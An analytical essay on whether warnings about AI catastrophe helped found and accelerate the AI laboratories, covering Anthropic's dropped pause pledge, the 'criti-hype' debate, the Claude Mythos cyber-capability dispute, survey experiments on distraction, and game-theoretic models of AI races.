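Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several former employees, the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of them also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei.

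Amodei had described the danger more cautiously than Altman. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and that people should take this seriously "at the very least as a tail risk". In a March 2023 statement, summarised in The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Anthropic conceded that nobody knew how to make powerful systems reliably safe, that competition could encourage unsafe releases, and that its own research might fail.

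Most of Anthropic's early employees and much of its early money came from the AI safety community. Many of the employees belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. Tallinn led the first investment round, which raised $124 million. Another $500 million came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose head, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors until the police arrested him for fraud.

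Of the four companies, Anthropic owes the most to people who feared AI. But its founders were already building advanced AI when they started it. Semafor's sources say that Amodei had pushed forward the language models at OpenAI that eventually became ChatGPT. If he had stayed, OpenAI would have kept a strong research team and had one fewer competitor. Tallinn recalled being torn about the new company, because he thought it was good to have a laboratory focused on safety but also that "this is proliferation".

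xAI is the most puzzling case. Musk had called AI the "biggest existential threat" and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in March 2023, and four months later he announced a new AI company. Between the two, he told CNBC that he had been a "huge idiot", as Berger (2023), in *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT*, reports. But he was talking about having let go of OpenAI, which suggests that he wanted more control over AI and was not sorry that he had helped to develop it. ChatGPT had also shown by then that there was a large market. Fear may have been among Musk's motives, but he would have had enough reason to found xAI without it.

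Founders' motives are also hard to judge from what they say about risk. In an April 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn said that a company's leader may acknowledge the danger because he believes in it, or because doing so makes him more legitimate to employees who believe in it. Tallinn thinks many leaders are sincere. Altman's May 2015 email seems better evidence than a public speech, since he did not write it for the public, but he was writing to a billionaire who feared AI and whose help he wanted.

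### Landau-Taylor's argument

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, argued in Palladium in January 2025 that warnings about superintelligence inspired people to found the AI laboratories. To persuade people that superintelligence could kill them, activists must first persuade them that someone can build it and that it would be immensely powerful. An ambitious entrepreneur may accept both points and decide to build it himself. Landau-Taylor does not expect superintelligence soon and admires what the laboratories have achieved, but he criticizes the activists for bringing about what they said they wanted to prevent.

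He adds that effective altruism supplied the AI laboratories with people as well as ideas. From 2015 to 2022, he writes, its leaders invited the heads of the laboratories to speak and recruit at its conferences, and the movement inspired and sometimes trained a substantial share of the laboratories' best researchers.

Landau-Taylor also says that he saw this coming. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the Rationalist community, which had grown up around Yudkowsky's writing, why they thought their campaign would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. One of them was then the head of MIRI. By his account, both already knew the objection and agreed that the campaign could well make things worse, and neither argued that its benefits would outweigh the harm. He had imagined a contest with foreign projects, similar to the space race, but American companies ended up competing commercially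 with each other.

This is one man's memory of private conversations twelve years earlier, and DeepMind already existed when they took place. But the emails contain a similar warning from January 2016, when a correspondent told Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its technology openly might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever replied that becoming less open would make sense as AI came closer. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

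In February 2023 Altman made much the same claim as Landau-Taylor. He wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few took the idea seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing a man who had been attacking his company, but he was there when OpenAI began, and his remark about DeepMind fits what others say about Thiel.

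Yudkowsky said on a podcast that he had cried alone at night after OpenAI was created, according to the blog post *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023). This was despair at what other people had done rather than regret for his own part in it. Tallinn has come closer to regret. In 2023, disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded would not support a pause, he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He still thought Anthropic was more careful than its rivals, but wasn't sure that anyone should be doing such work. Landau-Taylor says that other leading figures have also expressed regret, but he does not name them.

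His argument explains Altman's behaviour well, but much of what he describes was not needed to warn people about AI. Tallinn bought shares, Open Philanthropy gave a grant and conference organisers brought in recruiters because they believed that careful people should take part. Katja Grace recalled that until the end of 2022 most people in AI safety dismissed slowing down. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founded before then, so their founders were mostly acting on the movement's advice. Only xAI was founded after a prominent public call for restraint, and its origins have the least to do with fear.

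### Whether the companies sped AI up by months or years

Other companies were already investing heavily in AI when OpenAI began. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, reported the salaries that OpenAI had to compete with. One researcher at Facebook earned $800,000 a year, and one at Google earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. These companies wanted better advertising, search and translation, regardless of Yudkowsky's ideas. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI then built its language models. The chips needed to train large models were also becoming cheaper.

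AGI itself was a much less popular goal. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman said it was impossible to overstate "how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to work on it. A large company might have used the same methods to improve its products for years before risking a fortune on one large general-purpose model.

A rough calculation, using Scher and colleagues' figure of a two-thirds yearly fall in the computation needed, shows what is at stake. Suppose that the new laboratories were willing to use *k* times as much computation on a model as anyone else would have been, and that the others would have used the same methods. The others would then have reached the same level later by

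log *k* / log 3 years.

If the new laboratories used twice as much computing power as other companies, they gained about eight months. Ten times as much would have gained them about two years, and a hundred times as much about four. The actual gain could be smaller, because chips also become cheaper and other companies' budgets grow, or larger, because some of the improvement in methods came from these laboratories and would have arrived later without them.

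With better records, historians could estimate more precisely how much sooner large language models arrived because of OpenAI. If Google's internal documents showed that it had planned and paid for a comparable model before OpenAI released one, the difference was probably months. Evidence that executives and investors repeatedly refused to pay for such models until OpenAI had shown that they worked would suggest a difference of years.

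Anthropic had a similar chatbot, Claude, which Tallinn says it could have released much earlier than it did. This also suggests that OpenAI's lead was short. But Anthropic's founders had learned to build such models at OpenAI, so Claude is weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI.

The founding of one laboratory also affected the next. Musk and Altman started OpenAI largely to compete with Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If DeepMind would have failed without money from Thiel and Tallinn, the later laboratories might not have been founded as they were. But Google had its own AI researchers, and Altman's email mentioned Google and not DeepMind. Fear of AI probably brought forward the first companies devoted to AGI by some years, and large language models by less. No one has produced enough evidence to support Torres's suggestion that there would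 be no race without that fear.

### What careful builders say they have changed

The laboratories' defenders reply that it matters who builds AI as well as when. If Anthropic can get its rivals to compete on safety, which it calls a "race to the top", it could speed up AI somewhat and still make the world safer.

Anthropic's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards that a model at each level would need. Anthropic (2026) states that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and that the ideas behind these policies informed laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. It also states that the policy led Anthropic's staff to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons,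 which the company began using in May 2025.

The timing supports Anthropic's claim that it influenced its rivals, although the company has an interest in reaching that conclusion and rivals may have adopted similar policies for other reasons.

There is less support for the general idea that people who fear AI build it more carefully. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, including Musk's xAI. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta, whose head Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" in 2016, rose from sixth to fourth. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all gradually abandoned their bans on military uses. This is one set of grades from an organisation that campaigns for restraint, but it should not be biased towards Zuckerberg.

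Tallinn told Hsu that Hassabis once wanted DeepMind to get comfortably ahead, then stop and spend the extra time on safety. The plan became unworkable once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, because people and ideas moved between the companies and none of them stayed far in front. If Tallinn is right, the founders who wanted a safer alternative to DeepMind took away its chance to slow down on its own. But nobody knows whether Google would have let Hassabis stop.

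Hassabis did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. He told Mallaby that a six-month pause would achieve nothing, because only the signatories would stop and nobody could monitor the rest of the world. He thought a long moratorium might be worse, because if AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, an amateur might then have a data centre's computing power at home. At present, he said, there are only a few leading developers, and they all know one another.

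This is a good objection to a pause that restricts only model training, but a weaker one to MIRI's proposal, which also covers research and chips. Hassabis's point about the small number of developers is also an argument against founding more labs.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a promise relevant to the case for careful builders. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic would have had to pause even if its competitors carried on.

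On 24 February 2026 it removed the promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant so far. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
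- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have made the later requirements easy enough to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

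According to Semafor, an executive gave a blunter reason, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that Amodei had recently said at Davos that AI was advancing too fast and that regulation should force the industry's leaders to slow down. The company still favoured restraint, but it no longer promised to pause by itself.

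By November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public, some of its former allies had lost patience with it. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' other charges, including the dropped promise and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

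The signatories want very different things. They include Torres, as well as Nate Soares, who wants nobody to build superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Such a broad coalition is evidence of widespread distrust, but its members may distrust Anthropic for opposite reasons, and some would presumably object just as much if the company did pause.

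Anthropic's announcement confirms that it weakened its commitment. The statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair, because the company published a long explanation on the day of the change. The statement does not compare Anthropic's safety with that of its competitors in detail. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Their view may be based as much on how advanced its models are as on how carelessly it builds them.

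Anthropic's dropped promise weakens the original case for founding the company most of all. Founding a careful laboratory makes sense if it will behave differently from the others when the danger becomes serious, and the calculation about joining depends on that difference. Anthropic now says that no single company can be expected to stop while its rivals continue. If that is true, a new laboratory adds one more company that will not stop alone, and its founders have to hope that its influence on rivals and governments will make up for this.

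## Whether warnings of catastrophe advertise AI

Anyone who warns that a product could end humanity also implies that it is, or soon will be, immensely powerful. Critics of AI risk talk suspect that much of the audience acts only on the claim about power. In their view, a customer concludes that the software must be very capable, an investor that its maker might come to dominate the economy, and a reporter that the story belongs on the front page, and none of them has to believe in extinction. Landau-Taylor described a similar effect on entrepreneurs, whom the warnings inspired to found laboratories, whereas advertising would help laboratories that already have something to sell.

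### From criti-hype to "doom trolling"

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology in society at Virginia Tech, gave the idea its usual name, "criti-hype", in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers promise, defines it as criticism that depends on hype about a technology and adds to it. One of the paper's examples is software that supposedly reads people's emotions. A critic who warns that this software could manipulate whole populations has accepted that it works, while the people it actually harms may be job applicants it misjudges.

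Vinsel was writing about critics, but Vice applied his idea to sellers when it introduced a podcast with him, remarking that predictions of ruin are "what people tell you when they're selling something." Others had already accused Elon Musk of warning about AI to increase his sales. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) responds that Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial, two years before critics began to question his motives. The donation suggests that he was worried, but his warnings could still have brought him customers.

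The charge that warnings of catastrophe advertise AI became common in May 2023, when more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* collected the reactions. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the signatories were in effect saying "hold me back!" and called it bluffing. He then told the magazine that most of them meant well. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the statement, said many people in the field had long had such fears privately.

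Academic critics broadened the charge. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls extinction scenarios "wishful worries", meaning imagined threats that overshadow current problems and help justify leaving control of AGI to a few people.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in April 2026, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. It begins in December 1953, when the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to keep asking for more evidence on smoking instead of directly fighting the evidence against it. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have found a different way to avoid regulation. They talk about a much larger harm that may come later, and say only they can prevent it, instead of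 disputing the harm their products do now. He thinks they more likely noticed that this story worked than planned it at a secret meeting.

Two months later Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote an article in The New York Times attacking what he called "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, a post about the article, he imagines Ford warning in a slick report that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He had in mind a report from Anthropic about AI that improves itself beyond human control.

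The comparison with Ford also shows why warnings might help sell AI when they would not help sell trucks. A warning that a truck may catch fire can only hurt sales, because the fault is of no use to buyers. But some of the abilities that make an AI model dangerous are ones customers pay for. A model that can break into a bank's computers can also find the weaknesses that the bank needs to repair.

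### Whether executives believe their warnings

Critics who call warnings of catastrophe advertising may mean any of three things. Some say executives don't believe their own warnings. Others accept that executives are sincere but object that they profit from the warnings. Still others say campaigners and academics with nothing to sell advertise AI unintentionally. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) makes this last accusation, arguing that well-meaning people outside the industry can promote its interests whenever they talk about existential risk.

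The best evidence of sincerity is what people said before their company had a product. Legg named AI as his chief worry for the century when DeepMind was a year old, and Altman told Musk privately in 2015 that he doubted anyone could stop it. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) records Altman saying in public that June, when he had no AI model to sell, that AI would probably end the world, and adding that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The remark suggests that he expected both danger and profit and was not much troubled by the combination.

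Altman's beliefs may have changed after 2015. In late 2023 he said he did not think humanity would go extinct and that he expected "the best world ever". A blog post he published in September 2024 on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. If fear attracted customers to ChatGPT, it is odd that he played down the danger as the business grew. A cynic could reply that OpenAI needed fear to attract its first donors and researchers, but not once it had customers.

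Most of the other people who have grown rich from AI never warned of catastrophe. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, the maker of most of the chips used to train large models, said in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that year that he was not at all worried about AGI. If talk of extinction were a reliable way to sell AI, both companies would have had good reason to talk about it too.

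Lobbying is another test of whether executives believe their warnings, though a less clear one. An executive who doesn't believe in the danger should oppose any binding rule based on it, unless the rule would hurt his competitors more than him. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. That year whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's employment agreements restricted staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities. Its opposition and the complaint seem to count against OpenAI's sincerity, although a person can fear AI and still dislike a particular bill. Companies that give similar warnings also don't always lobby for the same thing. In April 2026 Fortune described Illinois as a battleground between OpenAI and Anthropic over who should be liable for catastrophes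 that AI causes.

Newport argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, the only moral course is to stop building and try to stop everyone else, and that if they do not, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. This leaves out the executive who believes the warning and also believes that others will build AI less carefully if he stops. Newport rejects that excuse, saying in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that no principle of product safety lets a company sell something harmful because another country is selling it too. That is a serious objection to what the companies do, but it does not show that they are lying. Nor does Newport think the warnings are mainly a clever plan. He mentioned several possible motives, such as making a company seem important and shaping regulation to hold back competitors, but said the best explanation was that people in Silicon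 Valley normally talk this way.

### Whether warnings bring in money

The other two accusations depend on whether warnings increase investment or sales, not on whether anyone is sincere. No study seems to have measured that effect.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that warnings of catastrophe advertise AI. They cite figures showing that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused any of this growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid progress then made people worry, though they did not test this. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, so they have a stake in the question.

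Annual investment totals cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the letter calling for a pause followed in March 2023, and the statement on extinction came that May. A researcher could instead show investors descriptions of a company that differ only in whether they include a warning, and ask how much they would invest. Share prices in the hours after a warning would also help, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares until Anthropic's began trading in November 2026.

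There is better evidence that warnings attract staff. Newport told PBS that talk of an AI apocalypse helps companies recruit in San Francisco, where many of the best engineers share that outlook. This fits Anthropic's history, since most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Skilled researchers are among the scarcest things an AI company needs, so a warning could help a company a good deal even if it brought in no subscribers. But this mainly helps companies known for taking the danger seriously, and helps the industry as a whole much less.

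### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software.

Critics were suspicious of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, because it also kept most outsiders from checking the company's claims about the model. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the report "smells overhyped" for this reason. Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing in a podcast interview, covered in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. A few weeks later, OpenAI offered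 its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted people who defend critical infrastructure. Axios's *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said the model was about as capable as Mythos. OpenAI had either come to think such caution was reasonable or was copying Anthropic's marketing.

Outsiders eventually tested the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found it better than earlier models, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The fullest assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviewed the public evidence in June. Anthropic had claimed a leap both in finding software flaws and in exploiting them, which means working out how to use a known flaw to crash a program or take control of it. Epoch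 AI's review treats the two skills separately.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks of how well models exploit flaws into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several benchmarks.

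The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and an organisation that searches much harder will find more flaws even with an old model. A start-up reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear, and probably lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

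So Anthropic had good grounds for its claim about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, but may have exaggerated the model's ability to find them. The benchmarks suggest that Newport underestimated the first ability when he told PBS that Mythos was not a revolutionary jump in either.

The episode also shows how someone with nothing to sell could have advertised the model. 80,000 Hours published a video explaining Mythos a few days after the announcement, before most independent tests. When critics said that the video and the press had exaggerated the model's importance, the presenter replied in Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether they were right. If they were, he had passed on a company's inflated account of its own product to an audience that trusted him to be independent.

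### What a company risks by warning

If people believe an industry could kill everyone, governments have a reason to shut it down. Kayser-Bril's history supports this reply better than it supports his own conclusion. He points out that even the nuclear energy industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe, and takes this as a sign that the AI companies' trick is new. But nuclear companies presumably minimised the risk because they expected fear to lose them customers and permits. Anyone who thinks fear helps AI companies has to explain why it would affect them so differently.

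Fear of its models soon worked against Anthropic. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model built on Mythos with safeguards meant to block its most dangerous hacking abilities. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that a company which presents its product as "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it eventually.

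Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Kahn thought the order might deter investors. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and the share sale went ahead that autumn. The warnings may not have been the main reason for the order. Officials said they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The administration was also already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, so some observers saw the order as further punishment.

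Other companies have also worried about the effects of frightening people. Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that in April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric while some of them faced personal attacks. Newport says executives stopped predicting the end of white-collar work at about the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares. If he is right about the timing, the companies did not expect that fear to appeal to investors. But he adds that they then began to talk more about superintelligence.

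AI companies may have thought extinction was a safer subject than jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, whereas concern rises when people hear about unemployment or mental health. A company that warns of extinction may therefore gain a reputation for power and responsibility without provoking many voters. This weakens the argument that no sensible business would use such a warning as advertising, though the June order shows that a government can react even when the public does not.

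A warning can be true even when it is profitable. As Wohlstetter replied to Raskin, even a devil might state a truth. Epoch AI wrote that the Mythos models' abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that releasing the models widely would probably force companies to repair flaws much faster. Even some of the industry's harshest critics object to the claim that such warnings are just marketing. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer accuse big technology companies of allying with the far right, yet they think that dismissing "doomerism" as advertising is dangerously inadequate for understanding what is going on. Anthropic's commercial interest in Mythos was a good reason to test the model independently, and those tests gave much better evidence than guesses about the company's motives could.

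### Experiments on distraction

Baker and Kayser-Bril also say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Researchers have tested this more directly than the claim about advertising. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

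Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

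Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the only sign of distraction. That result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

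This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias or lost jobs. We can learn little from it about the effect of several years of such headlines, and nothing about whether readers become keener to buy AI or invest in it. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the second experiment how powerful they thought AI was, which comes closest to a test of hype, but do not discuss the answers in the body of their article.

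Kayser-Bril complains mainly about politicians, whom the experiments did not cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril observes that a 2016 American government report and a 2021 European Commission document did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement on extinction and then praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed a few months later to weaken the EU's planned AI law.

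The order of events fits his theory but doesn't show that the statement changed her mind, since companies were also lobbying against the law on commercial grounds. California is a counterexample. Swoboda and colleagues note that the governor who vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms.

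## Whether warnings feed races between companies and states

Rival companies and governments also hear the warnings, and they can respond by trying to build the technology first. How much of a warning they believe largely determines whether it pushes them towards a race or away from one.

### How a warning changes a competitor's incentives

Suppose that a company or a government is deciding whether to race for advanced AI. It has a chance *p* of winning a prize worth *V*, and racing adds a risk *r* of a disaster that would cost it *L*. If it neither gains nor loses anything by staying out, racing is worth

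*pV*(1 − *r*) − *rL*.

Racing stops paying when *r* rises above *pV*/(*pV* + *L*). The numbers in the table are illustrative, and *p* is 0.5 throughout.

| What the competitor believes | *V* | *r* | *L* | Value of racing | Racing stops paying when *r* passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 10 | 1% | 100 | 3.95 | 4.8% |
| AI is more dangerous than it thought | 10 | 5% | 100 | −0.25 | 4.8% |
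| AI is more dangerous and more powerful | 50 | 5% | 100 | 18.75 | 20% |
| The same, and a disaster would be far worse | 50 | 5% | 500 | −1.25 | 4.8% |

A warning that convinced the competitor only of the danger would turn racing into a slightly losing bet. But in most warnings about superintelligence, the danger comes from its power. A competitor who believes in both the power and the danger may raise its estimates of the prize and the risk fivefold, which would make racing worth about 19 instead of about 4. The warning will restrain it only if it puts the added risk above 20 per cent, where the danger outweighs the larger prize.

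The last row is the best defence of the people who give the warnings. They also say that the loss would be far greater than anyone had supposed, and a competitor who accepts that too should hold back. But the warnings can still feed a race among those who accept the claim about power and discount the rest. That claim is probably the easiest to believe, because people can see the products improving but haven't seen the disaster.

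The risk *r* includes only the danger a competitor adds by racing, so even someone who greatly fears AI may put *r* near zero if they expect others to build AI anyway. The formula also assumes that a competitor loses nothing by staying out, which is wrong for a government that dreads a rival's victory.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, included that dread in a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a ceiling *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

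The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own precautions. They found that it depends on what the teams know. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the next team divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, which means complete precautions. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If *e* is only 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, because the runner-up has less to gain by taking risks to overtake. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all *n* teams choose the same level, *μ*/(*en*), again up to a maximum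 of 1.

Their formulas give the chances of disaster below. A higher *μ* means skill matters more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

| Teams | *e* | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

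In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. Once teams know their own, sharing that knowledge can raise or lower the risk, and it lowers it in the third row, where enmity is low. Going from two teams to five greatly increases the risk, which counts against founding another laboratory, even a careful one.

The information in the model is about capability, not danger. Every team already knows exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of precaution, and skimps on safety anyway. The model therefore gives reason to doubt that warnings alone will stop competitors, but no reason to think that warnings do harm.

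A warning could still make the model's race worse by raising enmity, *e*. A government that believes the first superintelligence will rule everyone else has an *e* close to 1. The US treasury secretary's view that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead is close to that belief. Warnings also often contain information about capabilities. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. But in June 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic supported a warning about self-improving AI by disclosing that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code. A rival could learn from this how far ahead Anthropic was, whether or not it took the danger seriously.

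### What the Pentagon wanted from Claude

Landau-Taylor expected governments to react much as entrepreneurs had. Writing in Palladium in January 2025, he predicted that if activists persuaded the US government that AI was the key to the future and too dangerous to leave to companies, the government would "drive research and development for military purposes". He said it had done so with every powerful technology of the past hundred years. He expected many of the same researchers to move to military laboratories and keep talking about safety.

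A year later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he described military AI as a race. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. He wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

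"Alignment" is a term from AI safety research, so Hegseth or his staff had evidently met the researchers' arguments. They seem to have accepted a large *V* and a small *r*. But Hegseth attributed the race to the pace of commercial innovation and did not mention superintelligence. He also planned to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in AI instead of taking over the research. Landau-Taylor was right that the military would want AI badly. But he had predicted what a government would do once it thought AI was too dangerous for private companies, and this government did not think it was.

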